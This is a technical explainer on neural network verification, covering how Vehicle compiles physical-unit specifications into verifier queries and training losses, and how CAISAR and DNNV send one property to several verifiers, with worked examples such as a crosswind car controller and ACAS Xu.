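Whoever writes VNN-LIB has to normalise the bounds and negate the property by hand, so a query with an exact meaning can still encode the wrong property. Vehicle is a language whose compiler does the normalisation and negation, so the user can write "for every" directly and use metres or degrees. *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023) lists the language's aims: a specification should be written only once, work with any machine learning platform, refer to the problem space, and be exportable to theorem provers after verification.

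Vehicle is a functional language, so a specification is a list of definitions, mostly of functions, rather than a sequence of commands. Every value has a type, such as "real number" or "vector of two real numbers", and the compiler rejects a specification that uses a value of the wrong type.

### The wind-controller specification

The *Exporting to Agda* chapter of Vehicle's online tutorial contains a specification for the controller of the car in a crosswind. In that version, the network takes sensor readings in metres. The listing below adds the embedding function that Daggitt and colleagues use in *Vehicle*, where the network takes numbers between 0 and 1.

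```
type Input  = Tensor Real [2]
type Output = Tensor Real [1]

currentSensor  = 0
previousSensor = 1

@network
controller : Input -> Output

normalise : Input -> Input
normalise r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

safeInput : Input -> Bool
safeInput r = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25

safeOutput : Input -> Bool
safeOutput r =
  -1.25 < controller (normalise r) ! 0
    + 2 * (r ! currentSensor) - (r ! previousSensor) < 1.25

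@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall r . safeInput r => safeOutput r
```

- The `type` lines name two types: `Input` is a vector of two real numbers and `Output` is a vector of one.
- `currentSensor` and `previousSensor` are names for positions 0 and 1 of the input.
- `@network` declares that `controller` is a network from `Input` to `Output`. The specification doesn't name a file, so the user can check several candidate networks against it.
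- `normalise` is the embedding function. `r ! i` is element i of r, the pair of readings, and `foreach i` builds a new vector element by element. A reading of −4 metres becomes 0 and a reading of 4 metres becomes 1.
- `safeInput` is true (a `Bool` is either true or false) when both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road.
- `safeOutput` is true when the network's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, is strictly between −1.25 and 1.25.
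- `@property` marks `safe` as the statement to verify. `=>` means "implies", so every r that satisfies `safeInput` has to satisfy `safeOutput`.

In `safeInput`, `forall` ranges over only two values of i, 0 and 1, so the line is shorthand for two conditions. The `forall` in `safe` covers infinitely many values of r, so checking it requires a verifier.

The expression in `safeOutput` estimates the car's next position. If the car kept moving sideways at the same rate, its next reading would be twice the current one minus the previous one. The network's output is a change in sideways velocity, so adding it gives the corrected estimate. For readings of 1 metre and then 2 metres, the uncorrected estimate is 3 metres, and the controller must return a number between −4.25 and −1.75.

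The user supplies the network on the command line, together with the name of a verifier (here Marabou):

```
vehicle verify \
  --specification spec.vcl \
  --network controller:controller.onnx \
  --verifier Marabou
```

### What the compiler's checks catch

The version of this specification printed in *Vehicle* has three slips that, under the tutorial's rules, would make the compiler reject it. It defines the name `currentPosition` but later uses `currentSensor`. Its `normalise` function needs `foreach` to build a vector but uses `forall`, which gives only true or false. It also declares that `safeOutput` takes an `Output`, a vector of length one, although `safe` passes it an `Input`. Daggitt and colleagues presumably ran a corrected file, because the Agda code they generated has none of these slips.

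Leaving out `normalise` would cause no error. `normalise` takes an `Input` and returns an `Input`, so metres and normalised numbers have the same type, and `controller r` type-checks just as `controller (normalise r)` does. The verifier would then check the network on inputs from −3.25 to 3.25 instead of 0.09375 to 0.90625. The Vehicle tutorial's ACAS Xu specification has a separate name for raw measurements, `UnnormalisedInput`, which helps readers, but it defines the name as a synonym of `Input`, so the type checker treats them as the same type.

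### From the property to two queries

*Efficient compilation of expressive problem space specifications to neural network solvers* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes the compiler's algorithm. In the steps below, a is the current reading and b is the previous one, both in metres.

The compiler starts by replacing every defined name with its definition. `safe` becomes a single statement: for every a and b between −3.25 and 3.25,

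−1.25 < controller((a + 4)/8, (b + 4)/8) + 2a − b < 1.25.

The compiler then negates the statement, because a verifier can only search for an input that satisfies a condition. The negated statement is that some a and b between −3.25 and 3.25 make the expression at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. The compiler records that it negated the statement so that it can reverse the verifier's answer later.

Any conditionals have to go as well. `if c then p else q` becomes "c and p, or not c and q". A conditional that returns a number takes an extra step, as in this example from the compilation paper:

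```
0.5 <= (if (forall (a : Real) . f [a] >= 1) then 0 else 1)
```

The compiler moves the comparison inside the branches, giving 0.5 ≤ 0 if the condition is true and 0.5 ≤ 1 if it is false. Only the second comparison holds, so the whole line reduces to whether f(a) < 1 for some a. The wind-controller specification has no conditionals.

Next, the compiler replaces each use of the network with new variables. The controller's output becomes Y0, its inputs become X0 and X1, and the compiler adds two equations:

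X0 = (a + 4)/8 and X1 = (b + 4)/8.

The compiler has to do the reversal before this step. Otherwise it would also reverse the equations that link the readings to the network's inputs, and a verifier could satisfy the query just by choosing values that violate those equations.

What remains is to remove a and b, which mean nothing to the verifier. The compiler solves the equations, giving a = 8·X0 − 4 and b = 8·X1 − 4, and substitutes the results everywhere. The limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the expression becomes

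Y0 + 2(8·X0 − 4) − (8·X1 − 4) = 16·X0 − 8·X1 + Y0 − 4.

The condition "at most −1.25 or at least 1.25" has two alternatives, so there are two queries. Both limit X0 and X1 to the same range. One asks for 16·X0 − 8·X1 + Y0 ≤ 2.75 and the other for 16·X0 − 8·X1 + Y0 ≥ 5.25. These match the two queries printed in *Vehicle*, which are in Marabou's own format. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the query for the upper limit is:

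```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))

; violation: the estimate is 1.25 metres or more
(assert (>= (+ (- (* 16.0 X[0]) (* 8.0 X[1])) Y[0]) 5.25))
```

A verifier that accepts only plain comparisons can't run this query, because the final assertion adds up inputs and outputs. Daggitt and colleagues stress in *Vehicle* that the compiler makes specifications easier to read and queries easier to produce, but doesn't let a verifier answer any query it couldn't already answer.

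The compiler copies comparison signs exactly, so the author's choice between `<` and `<=` determines how borderline cases are treated. In the tutorial's version of ACAS Xu Property 3, clear of conflict has the lowest score only if its score is strictly below all the others, so a tie is not a violation. The competition's query for the same property uses `<=`, which makes a tie a violation.

### When the equations don't determine the measurements

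Each reading in the car example corresponds to exactly one network input. Suppose instead that a network receives only the sum of two readings, X = a + b, and each reading is between 0 and 1. This equation can't determine both readings, so the compiler substitutes a = X − b, which requires b to be between 0 and 1 and also between X − 1 and X. Some b meets both conditions exactly when X is between 0 and 2, so the query only needs to contain that range. This method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, eliminates a variable by comparing each of its lower limits with each of its upper limits.

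Because a variable can have different solutions in different alternatives, the compiler sometimes has to put the alternatives in separate queries. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, so the compiler keeps "or" inside a query where it can. This doesn't help much with current tools because, as Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge, most verifiers require a separate query for each alternative.

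### Turning the answers back into a verdict

For the car, the property is true if both queries are unsat and false if either is sat. If one is unsat and the other times out, it remains open. Other properties need a more careful record, such as this one from the compilation paper:

```
(forall a . f a > 0) or (exists b . f b < -5)
```

| Part of the property | Query | If sat | If unsat |
|---|---|---|---|
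| `forall a . f a > 0` | Does some a give f(a) ≤ 0? | Part is false | Part is true |
| `exists b . f b < -5` | Does some b give f(b) < −5? | Part is true | Part is false |

The same answer has opposite meanings in the two rows. The compiler stores the property as a tree, with "and" and "or" at the branches and groups of queries at the leaves. It marks each leaf whose property it reversed. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of vehicle-lang*, version 0.2.0 fixed a bug that wrongly reversed properties with no "for all" or "exists" over an infinite set.

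Vehicle saves the tree and the answers to disk along with a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file does. If someone retrains the network after verification, its hash will differ from the saved one, which shows that the saved result no longer applies.

### Reading a counterexample in metres

Suppose Marabou answers the upper-limit query with X0 = 0.75, X1 = 0.625 and Y0 = −1. These satisfy it, because 12 − 5 − 1 = 6 is more than 5.25. Vehicle puts the inputs into the equations it solved earlier:

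a = 8 × 0.75 − 4 = 2 metres, and b = 8 × 0.625 − 4 = 1 metre.

An engineer can interpret this without knowing the network's input format. The car was 1 metre from the centre, then 2 metres, and the controller reduced its sideways velocity by 1 when it should have reduced it by more than 1.75.

The conversion can introduce small errors. The Vehicle tutorial prints a counterexample to ACAS Xu Property 3 with a relative heading of 3.09999732 radians, but the property only covers headings of at least 3.10, so the printed point isn't strictly a counterexample. Normalising the printed heading with the tutorial's constants gives exactly 0.49338, and the distance and angle give −0.298553 and 0.009064. Marabou or Vehicle therefore probably rounded the solution to six decimals before the conversion, which moved the heading just outside the permitted range. The fault in the network may well be real,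 but confirming it would require running the network again with the heading raised to 3.10.

### Compile time and number of queries

Daggitt and colleagues report that the compiler produced 42 queries for ACAS Xu in 0.470 seconds, which is negligible compared with the hours a proof can take. Counting by hand also gives 42 queries for all ten properties, if each alternative becomes a separate query. Property 3 needs only one, because its violation is a single combination of conditions. Property 8 allows either of two pieces of advice, so a violation requires each of them to score worse than some other piece of advice. Each has four others that could score better, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 queries.

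For common kinds of specification, compile time grows linearly, which is hard to improve on because a query for an image has to list bounds for every pixel. According to its release notes, version 0.2.0 cut the compile time for a robustness property of handwritten digits from "~50 years" to 1.5 seconds per image.

Compilation slows down when there are many equations to solve. Vehicle reduces their number by treating an image as one variable until the specification refers to individual pixels. For example, if the specification adds a fixed vector c to an image a before passing it to the network, Vehicle solves a + c = X once. A naive compiler would create a separate equation, aᵢ + cᵢ = Xᵢ, for each pixel and search the whole specification each time to substitute the result, which means 784 searches for a 784-pixel digit image.

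The compiler also has to avoid sending the verifier more networks than necessary. The tutorial's Property 3 compares the clear-of-conflict score with four others and calls the network separately for each side of each comparison, making eight calls. The compiler merges calls that have the same input. It does this after solving the equations, because comparing the text would miss cases where another condition requires x = y, which makes f(x) and f(y) the same call.

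### Specifications that the compiler rejects

A "for all" and an "exists" can appear side by side, as in the table above, but not one inside the other:

```
forall (a : Real) . exists (b : Real) . f [b] ! 0 == a
```

This property requires that the network can produce every possible output. Its negation is that, for some output a, every input b gives an output other than a, and a query cannot express that inner "every". The restriction applies only to variables that range over infinite sets. When a variable has a finite number of values, such as a position in a vector, the compiler writes out each case.

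The other common reason for rejection is a non-linear relation between a measurement and a network input:

```
forall a . f [a * a * a] ! 0 >= 0
```

Removing a would mean solving X = a³, and the compiler can only solve linear equations. A target language with polynomials, such as VNN-LIB 2.0, doesn't fix this by itself, because a is not a network variable and so can't appear in the query. Here the user can remove a by hand, since every real number is the cube of some a and the property is therefore equivalent to f(X) ≥ 0 for every X. If a were limited to the range 0 to 2, X would be limited to the range 0 to 8.

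Properties about all possible functions, such as "for every function h, f(h(x)) = 0", are also out of reach.

Vehicle runs its type checker a second time with different rules, which track where non-linear expressions and nested quantifiers come from. Its error messages can then point to the cause. Some specifications are more than 300 lines long, so knowing only that one is non-linear would be of little use.

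### How far the compiler has been proved correct

An error in the compiler could make a false property appear true, and the published claims about its correctness don't quite agree. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt and colleagues write that they proved the compilation to verifier queries sound and checked the proof in Agda. The current version of the compilation paper argues for soundness informally and leaves a formal proof to future work. The Agda proof may cover a simplified language or an earlier algorithm, which would explain the difference. Neither paper reports a proof of the Haskell program that users run.

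An apparent error in the 2024 text of the compilation paper illustrates the need for a machine-checked proof. The rule for removing "x is not equal to y" produces `Or (Order Le x y) (Order Ge x y)`. If `Le` and `Ge` have their usual meanings, this is "x ≤ y or x ≥ y", which is true for any two numbers. The rule should use strict comparisons. The error may be only in the paper, but if the program also contained it, a verifier could return a "counterexample" in which x and y are equal.

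A complete proof would also need an exact definition of what the generated queries mean. Roy and colleagues have defined this for VNN-LIB 2.0, except for the network theory for ONNX, which is unfinished. Even then, the proof would apply only to real numbers. Daggitt and colleagues point out that solving for the measurements, removing "not equal" and translating comparisons are all unsound in floating-point arithmetic.

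In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) accept that anyone who uses a Vehicle result in a larger proof has to trust the compiler. They consider the risk of a mismatch low because the language is deliberately small. That is a reasonable argument about the language's meaning, but it is weaker evidence against bugs in a compiler that is still changing. Vehicle's manual warns that no stable version exists yet.

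### Whether compilation closes the embedding gap

For the car and for ACAS Xu, the Vehicle compiler can derive every bound on the network's inputs from limits in physical units, because both embedding functions only add constants and divide by constants.

With conditionals, an embedding can also treat some input ranges differently. If the deployed software reduces aircraft speeds above 1,200 feet per second to 1,200, the author can include that rule in `normalise`, and a proof of Property 3 would then also cover faster aircraft. However, the verifier has more cases to check. Applying the rule to both speeds gives four, and limiting all five inputs at both ends gives up to 243.

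Other embeddings don't fit this approach. A credit network might receive the logarithm of an applicant's income, which is not linear. The author could convert the income limits by hand and write the property in terms of the logarithm, but Vehicle is meant to replace that manual translation. For a camera image, nobody has a formula to put in `normalise`, so the author can only state limits on pixel values. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to language and vision because those fields lack clear criteria for correctness. The missing formula would remain an obstacle even if someone supplied those criteria.

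Vehicle allows nested networks, so when the embedding is a neural network, a specification can declare it with a second `@network` line and pass its output to the classifier. This includes the embedding in the proof, but the verifier then has to handle both networks together, and the property still has to describe the embedding network's inputs. For a sentence encoder, those inputs are numbers that represent pieces of words, and a set of sentences with the same meaning is no easier to define in terms of those numbers.

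Even when the embedding is linear, Vehicle cannot check that `normalise` matches the normalisation in the deployed software, because it has no access to that software. The tutorial's ACAS Xu specification, for example, compiles without warnings even though its speed range is wrong. Vehicle does make such a mistake easier to find. Each constant appears once, next to the name of the quantity it scales, so a reviewer can compare one short function with the deployed code instead of recalculating every bound in every query.

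## Using CAISAR or DNNV to put one property to several verifiers

Vehicle's compiler generates the queries, but someone still has to choose a verifier to answer them. Verifiers accept different inputs and perform well on different properties, so it helps if one specification works with several of them.

Running several verifiers on the same property used to take a lot of manual work. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) compared the input formats of 13 verifiers and found little overlap. Reluplex and Neurify had hard-coded properties, so checking a new property meant changing the verifier's code. Most of the others had their own Python interface or file format. Even the verifiers that read ONNX supported different sets of operations. The ERAN family supported 22, for example, and Marabou supported 12.

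The formats used at VNN-COMP have since removed much of this work, but verifiers still differ in what they can prove. In the CAISAR tutorial, Marabou fails to decide ACAS Xu Property 3 for one network within ten minutes, while nnenum proves it.

### Property 3 as a WhyML goal

CAISAR is an open-source platform from CEA List, a French research institute. It is built on Why3, an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct, and uses Why3's typed specification language, WhyML. CAISAR adds three kinds of object to WhyML:

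- Models: `read_model` loads a network and `nn @@ v` applies it to the vector v.
- Vectors: `has_length v 5` fixes the length of v, `v[i]` is one element, and `mapi` applies a function to every element.
- Datasets: `read_dataset` loads labelled examples from a CSV file, and `forall_` requires a property to hold for each of them. A single goal can therefore cover robustness for a whole test set.

This is Property 3, adapted from the tutorial, which uses an older name for `read_model`. The listing shortens the bounds, which the tutorial gives to 64 decimal places:

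```
theory Property3
  use int.Int
  use ieee_float.Float64
  use interpretation.Vector
  use interpretation.NeuralNetwork

  constant acas: nn =
    read_neural_network "ACASXU_1_1.onnx" ONNX

  (* intruder ahead and approaching *)
  predicate in_region (x: vector t) =
    (-0.303532:t) .<= x[0] .<= (-0.298552:t)
    /\ (-0.009550:t) .<= x[1] .<= (0.009550:t)
    /\ (0.493380:t) .<= x[2] .<= (0.5:t)
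    /\ (0.3:t) .<= x[3] .<= (0.5:t)
    /\ (0.3:t) .<= x[4] .<= (0.5:t)

  (* score number k is the lowest *)
  predicate lowest (scores: vector t) (k: int) =
    forall m: int. 0 <= m < 5 -> m <> k ->
      scores[k] .<= scores[m]

  goal not_clear_of_conflict:
    forall x: vector t. has_length x 5 -> in_region x ->
      not (lowest (acas @@ x) 0)
end
```

`t` is the type of 64-bit floating-point numbers, and comparison operators with a dot compare them. `/\` means "and", `->` means "implies" and `<>` means "not equal". The author writes the property itself as the goal and doesn't have to negate it.

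The tutorial treats ties inconsistently. In the code, clear of conflict counts as the minimum even if another score equals it, so a tie violates the property. But the tutorial's explanation requires clear of conflict to be greater than or equal to at least one other score, which a tie would satisfy.

### From the goal to a verifier's input

CAISAR processes the goal in several steps:

1. It loads the network and evaluates everything it can compute in advance. `has_length x 5` lets it replace the vector with five separate variables, and `lowest` becomes four comparisons.
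2. If the verifier searches for violations, as Marabou does, CAISAR negates the goal.
3. If the verifier can't handle "or", CAISAR splits the goal into several queries and combines the answers.
4. It writes the result in the verifier's format. For nnenum and α,β-CROWN, this is VNN-LIB. For general SMT solvers, CAISAR also translates the network into formulas.
5. Why3 runs the verifier and reports Valid, Invalid, Unknown, Timeout or Failure.

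The tutorial mentions the splitting in connection with Property 3, although one query should be enough for that property.

To try another verifier, the user changes one word on the command line:

```
caisar verify --prover nnenum property_3.why -t 10m
```

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) lists nine supported tools, one of which, AIMOS, only runs tests. Users still have to choose a tool themselves. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *CAISAR*, wanted the platform to choose a suitable verifier automatically, but in 2025 the team was still developing rules for this.

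### Moving part of the specification into the network

VNN-LIB 1.0 allows only one network per query. But CAISAR has been able to verify properties of several networks since version 2.0 (June 2024), according to the release history in OCaml's *caisar* (2025). It builds a new network that contains the others.

Alberti and colleagues give the example of two networks with five inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose first outputs must never differ by more than 0.125 on the same input. CAISAR can build a third network that passes the same input to a copy of each and subtracts one output from the other. The verifier then only has to check whether this difference can leave the range from −0.125 to 0.125. CAISAR can also feed one network's output into another, or do arithmetic on the inputs first.

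Roy and colleagues' objections to merged networks still apply, but users don't have to write the merging script. The option `--onnx-out-dir` saves the merged network for inspection.

CAISAR uses the same technique for physical units. The paper's version of ACAS Xu Property 1 gives the limits in feet and feet per second and defines the normalisation as a function. CAISAR turns that function into extra operations in front of the network, whereas Vehicle solves the equations and leaves the network unchanged. CAISAR's method doesn't require the embedding to be reversible, but the resulting network is more awkward to verify.

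Alberti and colleagues measured the cost on the ten ACAS Xu properties, checking each with normalised bounds and then in physical units. "Decided" in the table means that the verifier reported a proof or a counterexample:

| Verifier | Decided, normalised bounds | Decided, physical units |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 |
| maraboupy (Marabou's Python version) | 8 | 4 |
| Marabou | 7 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 |

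PyRAT timed out on four properties, and nnenum crashed on three because of a known bug. Marabou failed on all ten because it doesn't support an operation that CAISAR's method needs. Part of the slowdown comes from CAISAR handling each input as a separate number, while verifiers work best on whole arrays.

The maraboupy results are more worrying. All four of its answers in physical units were counterexamples, but nnenum proved all four properties. For Property 10, maraboupy reported a counterexample even with normalised bounds, although Marabou itself had proved the property. Alberti and colleagues suspect a problem with numerical precision, since CAISAR writes 64-bit numbers and the networks use 32-bit ones. They reported a related inconsistency to Marabou's developers. A user who ran only maraboupy might have looked for faults in the network, which is a good reason to run more than one verifier.

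The experiments with several networks gave almost no results. One property concerned two networks in sequence, with a small change to the first network's input. Within an hour, nnenum and PyRAT timed out, and maraboupy reported the property invalid, "most likely by finding a counterexample". On the property with the 0.125 limit, every verifier timed out. The experiments show that CAISAR can express such properties, but not that existing verifiers can prove them in this form.

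### Support vector machines and global robustness

A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier. To choose between two classes, it compares the input with selected training examples, weights the results, adds them up with a constant and checks whether the total is positive. With ten classes, it does this for each of the 45 pairs and outputs the class chosen most often.

CAISAR can rewrite these steps as network operations so that a neural network verifier can analyse them. To test the translation, Alberti and colleagues checked robustness for ten handwritten digits with PyRAT and with SAVer, a verifier made for support vector machines. Both verifiers found eight digits robust and two not robust. SAVer took 35 to 53 milliseconds per digit, while PyRAT took 19 to 22 seconds, roughly 350 to 550 times as long. CAISAR is therefore a poor choice for checking plain robustness of these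 models, but SAVer can't check anything else and no longer seems to be under active development.

CAISAR 5.0, released on 19 December 2025, added global robustness. The release notes don't define the property or give any timings. Ordinary classifiers can't satisfy global robustness over all inputs, so CAISAR may limit it to inputs that the network classifies with some confidence. Alberti and colleagues had named confidence-based properties as one of their next goals.

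The same release added an option that trades speed against precision for every supported verifier. The notes don't mention VNN-LIB 2.0, which had come out five days earlier.

### DNNV and its Python-based language

DNNV, from the University of Virginia, takes an ONNX network and a property in DNNP, a language embedded in Python. This is Property 3, adapted from DNNV's *Examples*:

```
from dnnv.properties import *
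import numpy as np

N = Network("N")
mean = np.array([[19791.091, 0, 0, 650, 600]])
scale = np.array([[60261, 6.283185, 6.283185, 1100, 1200]])

low = (np.array([[1500, -0.06, 3.10, 980, 960]]) - mean) / scale
high = (np.array([[1800, 0.06, 3.141593, 1200, 1200]]) - mean) / scale

Forall(x, Implies(low <= x <= high, argmin(N(x)) != 0))
```

Python calculates the normalised bounds, so the author can write the limits in feet and radians. But x is still the network's own input, so any counterexample has normalised values.

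A DNNP file can import other Python code, including the functions that prepared the training data. Users then don't have to copy a normalisation step by hand, but the property's meaning depends on the imported code. Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that WhyML gives stronger theoretical guarantees. That is true of WhyML itself, but CAISAR's additions for models and vectors are not defined in WhyML. Their meaning depends on CAISAR's interpreter, which users have to trust.

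DNNV can rewrite a property as a kind that the chosen verifier accepts. In an example from Shriver and colleagues, a clothing classifier that labels an image as a coat must not give "pullover" a lower score than "sneaker". MIPVerify can't check this because it only accepts robustness properties. DNNV therefore adds layers to the end of the network to sort each output into one of two classes, "violation" or "no violation". The property becomes "every allowed input is classified as 'no violation'", which has the form of a robustness property.

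DNNV also simplifies networks, for example by merging a normalisation layer into the layer before it. When a verifier reports a violation, DNNV checks it by running the network on the counterexample. A check like this would probably have exposed maraboupy's false counterexamples.

Shriver and colleagues measured DNNV's benefit by counting how many combinations of verifier and benchmark could run, using 19 benchmarks. Of 223 possible combinations, 68 ran without DNNV and 166 ran with it. The count doesn't measure whether the verifiers solved any of the verification problems.

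DNNV is no longer maintained in practice, although its developers haven't announced that they've stopped work on it. Ecosyste.ms' *dnnv* dates version 0.6.0 to 2 August 2022 and shows no pull requests (proposed code changes) in the most recent year it covers. PyPI's *Deep Neural Network Verification* still listed 0.6.0 as the latest version in October 2026. That version requires Python 3.7 to 3.9, which the Python project no longer supports, and DNNV's list of verifiers doesn't include α,β-CROWN.

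### What the developers claim about each other's languages

In *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024), the current version of the paper on Vehicle's compiler, Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey argue that DNNV and CAISAR restrict users either to templates or to whatever the verifier accepts. They say specifications in these languages therefore generally can't include normalisation, can't use "for every" and "exists" freely, and can apply only one network, and only once.

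DNNV's property language, DNNP, uses formulas rather than a set of templates. DNNV's *Introduction to DNNP* states that the language supports only "for every", with a single variable for the network's input, so it can't express monotonicity, which compares two inputs. By rewriting a property as robustness, DNNV can handle properties that a verifier like MIPVerify doesn't accept directly. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dnnv* shows that version 0.6.0 fixed a bug in properties that chain networks, so a property can involve more than one network.

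Daggitt and colleagues' claims about CAISAR are largely out of date. Version 2.0 added support for properties of several networks and an ACAS Xu specification with explicit normalisation. They cite only the 2022 paper on CAISAR, although they also cite a web page they accessed in December 2025. Their point about "for every" and "exists" is partly right, because CAISAR has to know the length of every vector and doesn't directly support nesting one inside the other. Vehicle doesn't directly support this nesting either.

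Alberti and colleagues are therefore right that CAISAR can express properties of several networks and send them to unmodified verifiers, but their experiments give little reason to expect those verifiers to return an answer. VNN-LIB 2.0 may work better, since it lets the verifier identify which networks are copies, and four tools proved properties of paired ACAS Xu networks at VNN-COMP 2026. The competition used different properties and networks from the CAISAR experiments, so the results aren't directly comparable.

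### Which one to use

| | VNN-LIB 2.0 directly | DNNV | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | Several networks, polynomial constraints, network variables only | "For every" over one network input | Several networks, linear arithmetic on inputs, support vector machines | Several networks, linear conversion from physical units |
| Back ends | Any verifier that reads 2.0 | 13 verifiers from 2021 or earlier | Nine tools, including α,β-CROWN | Marabou; VNN-LIB 2.0 in the current compiler paper |
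| Training support | None | None documented | None documented | Yes, as a training loss |
| Proof export | None | None documented | None documented, though Why3 can use interactive provers | Yes, including to Agda |

Writing VNN-LIB directly makes sense when the property is already about the network's inputs, as with robustness, and a short script can generate the bounds. It also gives verifiers the most information about properties that compare networks.

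CAISAR is the best choice for comparing current verifiers on one property, or for systems that include support vector machines. It accepts bounds in physical units, but using normalised bounds where possible is faster.

Vehicle suits requirements stated in physical units, especially if a project will also use the same property in training or in a larger proof. DNNV is mainly useful for reproducing older results, since its developers published ACAS Xu and other benchmarks in its format. A new project that chose DNNV would have to maintain the tool.

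## Compiling a property into a training loss

A verifier can show that a network violates a property, but it can't repair the network. Someone has to retrain the network, and more data of the same kind may not help. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network can't learn robustness from data alone, because the property covers inputs that appear in no data set. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026), Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits in the ordinary way, and these recognised 97.6% of the test digits. When Marabou checked whether the label stayed the same if each pixel changed by up to 0.2, it found a counterexample for every digit it checked.

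Property-driven training uses the specification during training as well as afterwards. Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are bad. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A true-or-false verdict gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the verdict the same. Property-driven training therefore converts the property into a number that measures how badly the network violates it.

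### From logical words to formulas

A differentiable logic is a rule for this conversion. It replaces "and", "or", "not", "implies" and "at most" with formulas that have a gradient almost everywhere. DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), which Fischer and others published in 2019, was designed for training networks. Fuzzy logics are much older and give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, set out the formulas for DL2 and for several fuzzy logics, including Łukasiewicz logic:

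| Expression | DL2 (a loss, 0 means true) | Łukasiewicz logic (a degree of truth, 1 means true) |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) | min(1 − a + b, 1) |
| A and B | A + B | max(A + B − 1, 0) |
| A or B | A × B | min(A + B, 1) |
| not A | No formula | 1 − A |
| A implies B | No formula | min(1 − A + B, 1) |

To get a loss from Łukasiewicz logic, training can use 1 minus the degree of truth.

DL2 handles "not" by rewriting the comparison inside it. "Not (a ≤ b)" becomes b < a, which DL2 treats as "b ≤ a and b ≠ a". The condition b ≠ a adds a fixed penalty when a and b are equal. "A implies B" can be rewritten as "not A, or B".

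Fuzzy logics have no comparisons, so anyone who uses a fuzzy logic has to choose a formula for "at most". The table uses the formula for "implies", which works for numbers between 0 and 1. Łukasiewicz logic also has a second "and", min(A, B), and a second "or", max(A, B).

### Two losses for the same input

Suppose a classifier gives each of three classes a score between 0 and 1, and class 0 should score highest. The property is y1 ≤ y0 and y2 ≤ y0, where yi is the score for class i. For one input, the scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, so the network violates the first comparison by 0.7 and the second by 0.6.

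The DL2 loss is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. In Łukasiewicz logic, the comparisons have degrees of truth 0.3 and 0.4. Their sum minus 1 is negative, so the first "and" gives 0 and the loss is 1. The second "and" takes the smaller degree, 0.3, so the loss is 0.7.

The last three columns below give the rate at which the loss rises with each score:

| Logic | Loss | y0 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 1.3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
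| Łukasiewicz, first "and" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz, min | 0.7 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With DL2, training raises y0 and lowers the other two scores. The first Łukasiewicz "and" stays at its minimum of 0 under small changes to the scores, so its gradient is zero even though the network is badly wrong. With min, the loss depends only on the worse comparison, so training doesn't target class 2's score until class 1's has fallen to the same level.

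For a milder violation, the choice between DL2 and the first Łukasiewicz "and" may not matter. If the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, both give a loss of 0.3 with identical gradients.

### Handling "for every input"

These losses concern a single input, but a property usually covers a whole region. Flinkow and colleagues therefore train the network to minimise the average, over the training examples, of

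prediction loss + λ × (largest property loss in the region around the example).

The prediction loss measures ordinary mistakes. The weight λ balances the two parts of the loss, and Flinkow and colleagues set it so that both have gradients of similar size.

Finding the largest property loss exactly would be as hard as verification, so training programs approximate it. The simplest way is to sample random inputs from the region, but this easily misses rare violations. For the earlier one-neuron network, y = max(0, x1 − x2) with inputs between 0 and 1, a batch of 100 random points would miss every violation of y ≤ 0.99 about 99.5% of the time.

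The alternative is to search for the worst input with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from some input in the region.
2. Keep the weights fixed and compute how the property loss changes with each number in the input.
3. Move the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If it has left the region, move it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat from step 2, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss at the input found.

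The search needs a gradient even where the property holds. At the input (0.5, 0.2), the one-neuron network returns 0.3, so the DL2 loss is max(0.3 − 0.99, 0) = 0. Small changes to the input leave the loss at 0, so a search that starts there can't move. If the loss were y − 0.99, it would be −0.69 and would still rise with x1 and fall with x2. In five steps of 0.1, the search would reach (1, 0), where the output is 1 and the property fails.

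### Vehicle's loss functions

Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found mismatches between training losses and verifier queries, even for simple robustness properties. Vehicle generates both from one specification. This Python code, adapted from Daggitt and colleagues, gets a loss for the wind controller:

```
import vehicle_lang as vcl

loss_fn = vcl.load_loss_function(
    specification_path="controller-spec.vcl",
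    property_name="safe",
    target=vcl.DifferentiableLogic.DL2)

loss = loss_fn(controller=model)
```

The compiler separates the limits on the sensor readings from the condition on the network. The limits, ±3.25 metres, define the region from which the training program takes its inputs, and the condition becomes the formula. In the earlier counterexample, where the readings are 1 metre and then 2 metres and the output is −1, the estimated position is 0.75 metres past its limit, so the DL2 loss is 0.75. The loss rises with the output, so training lowers the output.

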